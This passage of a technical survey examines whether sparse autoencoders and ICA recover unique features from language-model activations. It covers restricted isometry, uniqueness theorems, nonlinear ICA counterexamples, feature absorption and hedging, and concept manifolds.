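| Distribution of sources | At most one Gaussian, or none if the data are noisy | Active coefficients may be Gaussian |
| Sources active at once | Any number | At most k, with 2k no larger than the dimension |
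| More sources than dimensions | Directions fixed, values not | Both fixed |
| Number of sources | Fixed by the data | Needs an upper limit in advance |

For language models, neither ICA nor sparse dictionary learning has clearly weaker assumptions. Concepts in text are not independent, which favours sparse dictionary learning. But its theorems require a hard limit on the number of active features, while ICA allows every source to be slightly active all the time.

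### When reconstruction is only approximate

Suppose a dictionary in three dimensions has the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and two are active at a time. The spark condition fails because it needs four dimensions. Yet with enough data we can still find the atoms. The data lie on six planes, one for each pair of atoms, and the atoms are the only directions in which three of these planes meet.

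A dictionary can be identifiable even where its codes are not. The point (1, 1, 0) is the sum of the first two atoms and also the sum of the last two. Few data points will fall exactly on the line through the origin and this point, but many may fall near it. For example, (1, 1.01, 0) has one exact code, which uses the first two atoms, but the sum of the last two is only 0.01 away. If we tolerate errors of that size, we can't tell which pair was active.

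Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, deals with this by strengthening the spark condition. A dictionary D with atoms of length one has the *restricted isometry property* at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. To compare two k-sparse codes, we need this for every z with up to 2k non-zero entries, and we need δ < 1. The spark condition says that different codes give different points, whereas this one says that very different codes give points that are far apart. If two codes both reconstruct x to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes themselves are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. For a dictionary of two atoms, δ is simply the absolute value of their cosine similarity. In the example above no δ below one will do, because the code (1, 1, −1, −1) gives zero.

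Checking this property directly would require testing every combination of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore relax it. They take two independent data points, pool the atoms active in either, and require the inequality to hold for all codes that use only those atoms. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. It can guarantee unique codes only for data similar to the data used to check it.

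To measure how nearly it holds, they take a pooled set S and the matrix G of inner products between its atoms, and compute

tr(G²)/|S| − 1

This is the average squared distance of the eigenvalues of G from one, and it is zero if the atoms are perpendicular. For a TopK autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, the average was 0.18. Sets of 80 random directions in that space would give about 0.10. But the theory depends on the eigenvalue farthest from one, and 80 eigenvalues can have an average of 0.18 even if one of them is zero, so we can't conclude from this measurement that δ is below one.

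### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues use the ambiguity of codes to prove an impossibility theorem. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder that produces k-sparse codes and reconstructs the data to within some error has an alternative, provided the problematic atoms are used. The alternative is also continuous and has the same dictionary, the same sparsity and an equally small error bound, but it activates different atoms on some inputs.

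For k = 2, the construction puts four atoms in a plane, two along the axes and two between them, at (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is the sum of the two axis atoms, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Either pair can rebuild every point in the plane, so one encoder can always use the axis atoms and another the other two.

The general construction is an extreme case because all the atoms lie in a subspace of only k dimensions. The dictionary of a working SAE spans many more dimensions than the number of atoms active at once, so the theorem doesn't show that real SAEs have this defect. It still implies that finding the same dictionary twice is not enough to conclude that the codes agree. This matters for interpretability because researchers use the codes to say which features are present in a given input.

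Their second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must agree on both. Both have K atoms of length one and codes with k active atoms, and the proof makes six assumptions:

1. The approximate restricted isometry property holds for both dictionaries with some δ < 1.
2. For each atom, there are two observed sets of active atoms that share only that atom. For any two atoms, there are also two observed sets with nothing in common, each containing one of the pair.
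3. The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, and ε is below a threshold that depends on the other constants.
4. On each observed set of active atoms, the coefficients vary in all k directions, and their probability density is bounded below on some region with positive volume.
5. No activation is longer than some bound B.
6. Each code is the least-squares best fit for the atoms it uses.

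The conclusion is that one reordering of the atoms, with sign changes, brings the two dictionaries and all their codes close together. Matched atoms differ by at most 2ρ, and matched codes by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ)

where

ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The constant ζ measures how varied the codes are on each set of active atoms. Both bounds shrink to zero as ε does. The proof first matches subspaces and then intersects them, as Hillar and Sommer's does, but it also tracks the errors.

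Nelson and colleagues later formalized the main part of the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and found a gap. The proof needs k varied data points that use the same atoms in both autoencoders, but the original fourth assumption guaranteed only one such point. The version above fixes this. The Lean proof also showed that the theorem doesn't need the sixth assumption or the second half of the second assumption.

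Current SAEs are far from satisfying the third assumption. The proof requires ρ ≤ √(1 − δ)/4. Even in the most favourable case, with perpendicular atoms and activations of length one, the error for k = 40 must stay below about 0.7 per cent of an activation's length. The SAEs trained on Pythia-160M had mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations of length one, so a typical error was about 40 per cent of that length. The theorem explains why better reconstruction should make SAEs more repeatable, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these SAEs agree, and in practice retrained SAEs agree only partly.

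Since the theorem only compares two SAEs with each other, it concerns statistical and not structural identifiability.

### Features that split

The theorems so far treat the number of atoms as known, or nearly so. In practice, a larger SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) defines identifiability in a way that allows for this splitting. Suppose n features explain the data with non-negative coefficients. They are identifiable if the features of any rival explanation fall into n separate groups, and a non-negative combination of each group points in nearly the same direction as one of the original features. For example, a feature for numbers could split into one for dates and one for prices.

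Data provably have such a minimal set of features under four main conditions. Each data point uses at most a fixed number of features, even as n grows. When a feature is present, its coefficient is not negligible on average. The feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Among the data points that use one feature, the share that also use any other given feature must be far below 1/√n. The result covers superposition and makes no assumption about the probability distribution of the coefficients.

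The last condition is severe. With 4,096 features, 1/√n is 1.6 per cent, so a feature for Paris could hardly ever appear together with one for France. The theorem also applies only to rival explanations that satisfy the same conditions, so it doesn't rule out one whose features often occur together. And because it allows features to be split, it doesn't determine how finely to divide them.

Chen and colleagues also provide a training algorithm that adjusts each unit's offset to control how often the unit is active. They prove that the algorithm recovers all the features of data drawn from their model. In their synthetic tests, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

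### What the encoder can recover

Uniqueness theorems for sparse codes allow any method of computing the codes, but an SAE usually computes them with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off. This is a problem for Song and colleagues' argument that TopK autoencoders satisfy the spark condition. They show that the condition holds if decoding any k-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. The proof is correct, but with the encoder they describe, an overcomplete dictionary can't meet this requirement when k is at least two.

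To see why, take a code in which only atom i is active, with coefficient one, so that the decoded point is the atom itself. The encoder takes the point's inner product with every atom and keeps the k largest. To recover the code, it must return zero for every atom except i, so the second-largest inner product must be zero, and so must all the smaller ones. The same holds for every choice of i, so all the atoms would have to be perpendicular, which is impossible because there are more atoms than dimensions.

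Nelson and colleagues saw the effect of the encoder in synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. When they allowed negative coefficients, the active atoms in two trained SAEs overlapped by 49 per cent. When they kept the same two dictionaries but searched step by step for the best codes, the overlap rose to 91 per cent.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. They analyse an SAE whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder, with no offsets and no L1 penalty. In one example, two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, so only their difference of 0.2 reaches the activation. The SAE returns 0.2 for the first and zero for the second. But the values 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation, so the mixing has destroyed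 the information that any method would need to recover the true values from it.

They prove that recovery becomes exact as the probability that a feature is zero approaches one, provided that no two feature directions are less than 90 degrees apart. In that limit, nearly every activation that contains any feature contains only one, so no other feature interferes with it. This is the k = 1 case, as in the example of three lines in the plane. The spark condition allows many more features to be active at once, but a one-step encoder can't take full advantage of this.

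Cui and colleagues also state that the optimal SAE is unique in this limit when it has as many atoms as features, but there is an exception for ReLU encoders. Suppose four features lie in a plane, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes. An SAE with those four atoms reconstructs every point perfectly, because each coordinate is its positive part minus its negative part. The same is true if we rotate all four atoms together by any angle. The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so it is zero at every angle, however sparse the features are. Allowing only one active atom per point fixes the atoms' directions, because a point on an axis can then be reconstructed only by an atom along that axis.

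## Why the guarantees fail when sources are mixed nonlinearly

ICA and sparse dictionary learning both assume that the data x are a linear mixture of sources s, written x = As. Suppose instead that x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function and there are as many independent sources as observed variables. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) shows that infinitely many sets of independent sources then explain the same data. These sets differ in much more than order, sign and scale, so independence alone does not identify the sources.

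*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to construct one family of such sets. Let Fᵢ(s) be the probability that source i is at most s, and let Φ be the corresponding function for a standard Gaussian.

1. Turn each source into a Gaussian by replacing every value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile: zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(sᵢ)).
2. Rotate the result: w = Rz. Since the zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians, so are the wᵢ.
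3. Undo the first step: s̃ᵢ = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(wᵢ)).

The new variables s̃ are independent and have the same distributions as the original sources s, but each one generally combines several of those sources. Every step is invertible, so we can recover s from s̃ and then apply f. This gives a new mixing function f̃ with f̃(s̃) = f(s) = x at every data point.

In the two-voice example with Laplace distributions, the first voice might be at 2 while the second is silent. The first step turns (2, 0) into (1.89, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (1.33, 1.33), and the third step gives (1.20, 1.20). The new description shows two equally active sources when only one person is talking. An ordinary rotation would give (1.41, 1.41), but ICA rules it out because its two blends are dependent. The curved version's blends are independent, so ICA can't rule it out the same way. Non-Gaussianity doesn't help, because the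 first step turns any continuous distribution into a Gaussian. ICA succeeds in this example only because the microphones mix the voices linearly and ICA considers only linear alternatives.

A construction that Darmois published in 1952 goes further. Call the first recording, x₁, a source. For the second source, take the percentile of x₂ among all moments with the same x₁:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

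Whatever the value of x₁, this percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the percentile determine both recordings. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner call this absurd, because any observed variable could then count as an independent component. Gresele and colleagues note that the construction works even if the true sources are dependent. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence for the model when mixing is unrestricted, because such components always exist. It would be some evidence if mixing were linear, since most distributions can't be linearly unmixed into truly independent components.

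In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues applied a variation of this argument to deep generative models. A variational autoencoder, for example, learns a decoder that turns random latent variables into images. A good fit to the images cannot guarantee that each latent variable stands for one factor, such as an object's size or colour, as people had hoped. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that these models usually make the problem worse by drawing the latent variables from independent standard Gaussians. A rotation is then enough to mix the variables without changing the fit, because the first matrix of the decoder can absorb it.

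### What restores identifiability

The constructions above treat the data as unordered, independent samples, so one remedy is to use more information about each sample. Suppose we also observe an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the segment of a recording, and that the sources are independent given u, but their distributions change with u. Any alternative set of sources must then also be independent for every value of u. In the earlier example, one speaker talks twice as loudly in the second half of a recording. If both voices are Gaussian with unit variance in the first half, the blends (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2 are independent in that half, but in the second half their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which rules them out as alternative sources.

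Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a strong theorem of this kind in 2020. As Hyvärinen and colleagues summarise it, the theorem requires known segments, sources that follow an exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussian) within each segment, and parameters that change enough between segments. Under these conditions, each source can be recovered only up to a function of that source alone. In the simplest models this function is the square, so the source's sign is lost at every time point.

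Order in time can replace the auxiliary variable. If each source depends on its own past, any alternative set of sources must be independent of one another at every time lag as well as at the same moment. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that this constraint identifies the sources up to monotonic functions, provided that they are sufficiently dependent over time and sufficiently non-Gaussian. Text also has an order, but the usual SAE loss averages over single activations, so shuffling them would not change it.

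Another remedy is to restrict f. Gresele and colleagues require the sources to move the data in perpendicular directions at every point, meaning that the partial derivatives ∂f/∂sᵢ are perpendicular vectors. They reason that one source's influence is not fine-tuned to another's, just as speakers at a party do not choose their places to suit each other's effect on the microphones. The condition excludes many of the rival solutions, though they do not prove that it excludes all of them. Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for one subclass, the maps that preserve angles, according to *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023). But perpendicularity is a strong requirement, which neither the two voices in the microphone example nor features in superposition satisfy.

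One can also assume that each source affects only some of the observed variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) restates a condition of this type from 2022, called structural sparsity. For every source, some set of observed variables must have only that source in common. The condition has the same form as Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on dictionaries, with observed variables in place of data points. A single source that affects every observed variable violates it. If the lighting affects every pixel of an image, any set of pixels affected by the position of a cup is also affected by the lighting.

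### What training fixes in a network

None of these remedies matches how people train language models. However, training restricts the representations in another way, which suggests a two-stage argument. Training determines a network's representations up to a linear map or a rotation, and ICA then determines the rotation.

Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma proved the basic result for the first stage in 2021. A language model multiplies its final vector η(x), computed from the context x, by a vector t(y) for each possible next token y:

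log q(y | x) = η(x)·t(y) − A(x)

where q is the predicted probability and A(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes A(x):

log q(y | x) − log q(y₀ | x) = η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀))

Now suppose that a second model with vectors η′ and t′ makes the same predictions. Write this equation for D tokens, where D is the dimension of η, and collect the differences t(y) − t(y₀) as the rows of a matrix M, with M′ for the second model. Then Mη(x) = M′η′(x), so

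η(x) = M⁻¹M′η′(x)

and the two models' final vectors differ only by a linear map. The proof needs D + 1 tokens for which both matrices are invertible, which is easy to satisfy with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It also needs both models to give the same probabilities in every context. Two models trained to the same unique optimum would do so, but real ones agree only roughly, and Nelson and colleagues, in their paper on statistical and structural identifiability, cite a proof from 2025 that a small divergence between predictions does not ensure similar final vectors.

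Interpretability researchers mostly study earlier layers, which affect the output nonlinearly. Nelson and colleagues' first theorem covers these. Let r be a representation inside the network and g the function that the remaining layers compute from it. For two trained networks, the theorem assumes that

- g(r) = g′(r′) on every input,
- g and g′ are smooth and never map two representations to the same output,
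- neither stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L, and
- the possible representations form a bounded convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Then r and r′ agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the set of representations and c depends only on its dimension. To prove it, apply g to r and then the inverse of g′. This gives a map from r to r′ that nearly preserves distances, and such a map must be close to a rigid motion.

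The bound is too loose to be numerically useful. In three dimensions, c is about 18.8, so if L exceeds 0.0014 (a distortion of 0.14 per cent), the permitted error is larger than the whole set of representations. The constant does not get smaller in higher dimensions. Under the second assumption, later layers also cannot discard any information. Convexity conflicts with exact sparsity because, when sparse data lie on a few lines, the points between the lines never occur.

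Nelson and colleagues also run into a problem when they apply the theorem to language models. They take the final vectors as the outputs, but Roeder's result fixes those vectors only up to a linear map. For example, doubling one coordinate of the final vector and halving the matching weights in the output matrix changes no predictions, but it is not a rotation. The same ambiguity affects earlier layers, so the argument establishes approximate agreement only up to a linear map. That is enough for the second stage, because whitening reduces a linear map to a rotation.

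### Adding ICA

In the second stage, we whiten the representations and choose the axes that maximise a contrast function. Nelson and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if two sets of representations agree up to a linear map with error ε, the results of this stage agree up to order and sign with error Kε + K′ε², where K and K′ do not depend on ε. They assume that no direction has a variance close to zero and that the contrast function is smooth with bounded derivatives. They also assume that the best axes are unique apart from order and sign, and that the contrast falls at some minimum rate as the axes rotate away from them.

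The theorem depends most on this last assumption, which is false for Gaussian representations, where every rotation scores the same, and for the evenly filled hexagon, where two different pairs of axes tie. In nearly Gaussian data, the peak is so shallow that the error bound becomes very large. So the theorem shows that if two networks agree up to a linear map and their representations have special axes, those axes will be nearly the same, but it doesn't show that such axes exist. It doesn't require the components to be truly independent, which is helpful for real networks but leaves open what the axes mean.

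Nelson and colleagues tested both stages by aligning pairs of separately trained networks and measuring the remaining error as a fraction of the diameter of the representations. For two copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.219 when they only reordered the coordinates, 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA, which was fitted without comparing the two models, reached 0.202, a quarter of the best rotation's improvement. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, ICA achieved 59 per cent of that improvement, and the best linear map left an error of 0.036. Both stages therefore worked less well for the language models.

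A third theorem, on structural identifiability, gives conditions under which ICA on an autoencoder's representations approximately recovers the sources that generated the data. It assumes that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, that the function generating the data from them nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly with a decoder that also nearly preserves distances. Images of a white square sliding sideways meet the distance condition, because each step changes the same number of pixels.

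The condition is hard to check for real data, but ICA can still be useful. Nelson and colleagues applied it to a model of cell microscopy images and trained decision trees to detect which cells had a particular gene disrupted. For the gene MTOR, the score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.690 with whitened representations, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. Rotation does not change the information in the data, but a decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it benefits if the relevant information is concentrated in a few coordinates.

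### When Gaussian latents help

A theorem from 2026 seems to contradict all this, because it requires the latent variables to be Gaussian. It concerns LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give similar representations to two related views, such as successive video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of representations close to a standard Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider a world with N independent standard Gaussian latents z, which change between views according to

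z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The encoder sees only a nonlinear function of z. Let h(z) be the representation that it produces. If h(z) is exactly standard Gaussian, then

E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N

with equality only when h(z) = Qz for some rotation or reflection Q.

Hermite polynomials split each coordinate of h into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, a linear function of z has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one only 0.81, so any curvature increases the loss. The Gaussian distribution alone would not be enough, because rotating each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin also preserves a Gaussian cloud. That rotation is ruled out only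 because it makes the two views less alike, so LeJEPA relies on a form of time structure.

Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that the latents must be Gaussian if every optimal whitened representation is linear in them. The proof covers independent latents whose distribution stays constant over time and which change by a function of their current value plus independent noise. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a latent is monotonic but curved. In simulations with Gaussian latents, a linear readout explained over 99.9 per cent of their variance in up to 2,048 dimensions. With images of a two-jointed robot arm, the figure reached 95 per cent when the joint angles were Gaussian. When the angles came from the arm's actual movements, the best overall result was 80 per cent for one joint and 78 per cent for the other. For these movements, with views only one or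 two frames apart, the readout explained almost none of the second joint's variance.

LeJEPA can undo the nonlinear mixing, but it leaves a rotation Q unknown. ICA can find Q once the mixture is linear, but not if the latents are Gaussian, because their joint distribution is the same after any rotation. In this class of worlds, exact linear recovery is guaranteed only if the latents are Gaussian, so LeJEPA's and ICA's guarantees cannot both hold when there is more than one latent.

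Zheng and colleagues instead find the rotation by choosing the axes that give the fewest connections between latent and observed variables. A latent is connected to an observed variable if changing the latent ever changes that variable. If one latent moves a cup and another moves a knife, each affects only its own object's pixels, but a blend of the two affects both sets. They prove that this method recovers every latent up to order and sign if no two latents affect exactly the same observed variables, so a global latent such as lighting is allowed. In their experiments, it recovered individual latents from representations on which FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, failed.

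Their theorem also assumes that the effects of different latents on one observed variable never cancel in a fixed proportion. This assumption fails for any linear mixture in which an observed variable depends on more than one latent. For example, if a pixel's brightness is 2z₁ + z₂, raising z₁ by one and lowering z₂ by two always leaves it unchanged. The method therefore suits nonlinear relations between latents and pixels, and would not help with features that add up linearly in an activation.

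### How much depends on linearity

These problems affect interpretability only if the activations are a nonlinear mixture of the features. The steps from the world to text, and from text to a layer of the network, are certainly nonlinear, but the network may still produce activations that are a linear mixture of the features. If it does, the theorems on ICA and sparse dictionaries apply directly to the activations.

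We cannot tell from the activations alone whether the sources are mixed linearly. Even if a linear model fits the activations perfectly, the three-step recipe turns its sources into different ones that fit equally well through a nonlinear function. The best reason to prefer the linear model is that later layers read the residual stream through matrices, so they can extract a variable that lies along a direction in a single step, if not too many other variables interfere. This is only a partial reason, because a layer's nonlinear part could also decode a variable stored along a curve.

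ICA can tolerate slight curvature. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Buchholz and Bernhard Schölkopf showing that ICA still nearly recovers the sources if the mixing function nearly preserves distances on average. There is no such guarantee for a strongly curved component. The theorems in the previous two sections assume that everything in the activations enters linearly, apart from Gaussian noise or a small error. This assumption is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but the evidence from probes and steering supports only the weak form.

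## What happens when concepts are correlated, nested or continuous

Even if activations are a linear mixture of features, the features are unlikely to be independent. Every dog is an animal, thunder usually comes with rain, and colours shade into one another. Comon's theorem doesn't cover dependent features, and sparse dictionary learning can recover them only if the sets of active features vary enough.

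### Nested concepts

Let "animal" and "dog" be perpendicular directions a and d of length one. A dog gives the activation a + d, and any other animal gives a. With the true atoms, a and d, a dog has two coefficients of 1 and an L1 penalty of 2. Replacing the atom d with (a + d)/√2, which also has length one, lowers this penalty to 1.41, because a dog's activation is √2 times the new atom. The reconstruction is still perfect. Other animals have a penalty of 1 with either dictionary, so minimising the loss selects the wrong one. If one animal in five is a dog, the average penalty per animal falls from 1.20 to 1.08.

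When atoms have length one, a point's coefficients must add up to at least its length. With the second dictionary, every point reaches that minimum, so no dictionary can have a smaller sum without reconstruction errors. A hard limit on the number of active atoms has a similar effect. If only one atom may be active, the second dictionary can reconstruct dogs exactly, unlike the true one.

More data of the same kind won't help, because every set of active features that contains "dog" also contains "animal", which violates Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on variety. Everyone who minimises this loss still gets the same two atoms, so the learned dictionary is statistically identifiable even though it is not the one that generated the data.

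We can't tell from the activations alone whether a and d are the true features, because "dog" and "animal other than a dog" describe the same activations equally well. To prefer a and d, we need evidence that the network uses the direction a for dogs as well as for other animals.

### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found evidence of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked the model for the first letters of words and trained linear probes to find the direction for each letter. One SAE had an atom that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where an atom specific to that word was active instead. The "short" atom's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount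 of the "starts with S" direction.

Setting this atom's coefficient to zero affected the model's choice of letter far more than doing the same to any other atom. Removing only the part of the atom perpendicular to the probe direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction for "short", even though the main "starts with S" atom was inactive. This is called feature absorption.

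They also reproduced it with four perpendicular artificial features, one present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. An SAE with four atoms recovered all the features when they were independent. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the rarer feature's atom became the sum of the two directions. The common feature's atom kept the right direction but switched off whenever the rarer feature was present. So an atom can point exactly along the "animal" direction but have a nonzero coefficient only for animals other than dogs.

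Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main atom is completely inactive and one other atom has by far the largest effect.

Feature splitting has a similar cause. If dogs, cats and horses each get an atom, the "animal" atom covers only the remaining animals, and if none remain it disappears. In one SAE, separate atoms for upper-case and lower-case L replaced a single "starts with L" atom. Splitting does little harm if one can find all the parts. Absorption is harder to notice because the general atom seems to have a clear meaning and fails only on a few exceptions.

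### Correlated features

Features that are merely correlated can be recoverable. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used two perpendicular features. The second was present in 20 per cent of cases with the first and 10 per cent of cases without it. An SAE with two atoms recovered both features, but an SAE with one atom mixed them unless the L1 penalty was high.

Minimizing reconstruction error causes the mixing. Suppose a single atom has to represent both animals (direction a) and dogs (direction d), and one animal in five is a dog. The direction with the smallest squared error leans 13 degrees from a towards d, so its component along d is 0.24 times its component along a. In an SAE trained with these proportions, the ratio was about a quarter. When two features tend to exclude each other, the single atom instead acquires a negative component along the feature that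 has no atom of its own.

This effect, which they call hedging, occurs only when an SAE has fewer atoms than there are features. To look for it in Gemma 2 2B, they added 64 atoms to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones. The old atoms moved much less in wide SAEs, but even with 65,536 atoms they moved more than would be expected by chance.

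Allowing too few atoms to be active has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. They trained SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of active atoms. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With 18, it still found many of them, but with 5, every atom was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. They prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local optimum, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, and here they would have chosen the learned dictionary over the true one.

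The similarity between atoms gives some indication of the right L0. In the artificial data, atoms were closest to perpendicular when L0 was correct, because mixed atoms share components. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the atoms became sharply more similar when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that value also did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. But in one Gemma layer the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of higher values, so this test is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the correct one.

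### Which dependencies leave features recoverable

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that separates nested features from merely correlated ones. It applies to dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, non-negative coefficients and a constant offset b. Take two features whose coefficients, z₁ and z₂, are each sometimes zero, and let θ be the angle between their atoms. The condition then reduces to

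min z₂ ≤ (1 − cos θ) m₂ ≤ max z₂

where m₂ is the average of z₂ over all the data, but the minimum and maximum are only over points where z₁ = 0. The same must hold with the two features exchanged. If either fails, a small change to the atoms lowers the loss.

To see where the upper limit comes from, we start with perpendicular atoms and tilt the second towards the first by a small amount ε. The second atom now supplies some of the first direction, so we can lower z₁ by εz₂, which reduces the average penalty by εm₂. But z₁ would become negative at points where it was zero and z₂ was not. To prevent this, we raise z₁ everywhere by ε times the maximum of z₂ at those points, and adjust the offset b to compensate. The tilt therefore lowers the penalty unless that maximum is at least m₂.

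The condition fails for "animal" and "dog" at every angle. When "animal" is zero, "dog" is always zero too, so the condition requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two atoms identical. Independent features pass because each covers its full range while the other is off. Many correlated features also pass. For example, "Paris" and "France" pass even if they usually occur together, as long as each sometimes appears strongly enough without the other. Dorrell calls features range-independent if turning one off leaves the range of the others unchanged. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also pass if their atoms are perpendicular, or at any angle if each is absent at least half the time.

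Absorption turns nested features into mutually exclusive ones, such as "dog" and "animal other than a dog", which do satisfy the condition. The theory also explains hedging in nested features. If a dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it concerns only small changes to a dictionary. Suppose red things and triangles are independent, with perpendicular directions. The two atoms "red" and "triangle" meet the condition, but adding a third atom for red triangles cuts their penalty from 2 to 1.41. Dorrell shows that with enough atoms, some optimal dictionary uses only one atom for each data point. Points can then share an atom only if they lie on the same ray from b, so the L1 objective gives no natural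 reason to stop splitting features before each ray that contains data has its own atom.

Dorrell tested 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations on text like the training data, but some on very different text. This is good evidence that training had come close to an optimum. Absorbed features would also pass the test, so the result doesn't show whether the features were the network's own.

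### Continuous concepts

Some concepts vary smoothly instead of being present or absent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found the days of the week arranged in a circle and colours on a curved surface, shapes they call manifolds. When they moved activations along the curve from one value to the next, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does.

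The rotation problem returns when data fill a circle evenly, as hues might. If the circle has radius one, four atoms at right angles with non-negative coefficients can rebuild every point, with an average L1 penalty of 1.27. Eight evenly spaced atoms reduce the penalty to 1.05 and sixteen to 1.01, so adding atoms that each cover a narrower range of hues keeps lowering it. For any number of atoms, rotating the whole ring leaves the average penalty unchanged, so the data determine the plane but not the directions of the atoms within it. If the data are instead seven equally spaced points, like idealised days of the week, the penalty for seven atoms is lowest when each atom points at one day.

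Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of atoms spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the SAE uses this group for every point. In *tiling*, different atoms cover different regions. Tiling can be *shattering*, where separate regions have almost entirely separate atoms, or *dilution*, where many atoms overlap and no compact group represents the whole manifold.

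They prove that, under strong conditions, an ideal sparse code with low reconstruction error approximately captures the manifold. Some k atoms must span the manifold's subspace, and every pair of atoms in the dictionary must have an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.2 for k = 3. The theorem takes the k atoms as given, so it doesn't single out one basis for the subspace.

To test this, they built data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions, and trained TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 atoms on it. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. Fewer active atoms shattered the manifolds, and more diluted them. In Llama, they compared five types of SAE and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a manifold took many more atoms than its subspace had dimensions. On the manifold of calendar years, some atoms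 followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others followed the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why SAEs learn different atoms when retrained, since the runs may give "different but equally valid decompositions" of the same manifold. If so, the runs should find the same subspaces even when their atoms differ. The explanation applies only to concepts that are continuous or otherwise symmetric, and if it is right, SAEs have not found a unique basis within each of those subspaces.

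To work out which atoms belong together, Bhalla and colleagues estimated which pairs tend to be active together or exclude each other, after allowing for the influence of all the other atoms. Their method recovered groups for temperature and colour in Llama, whereas comparing the atoms' directions did not separate the known groups. They regard the method as a workaround, because many atoms respond to more than one concept.

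### Assuming less than independence

Independent subspace analysis is a version of ICA that looks for subspaces from the start. It divides the sources into groups and assumes independence only between groups, so that

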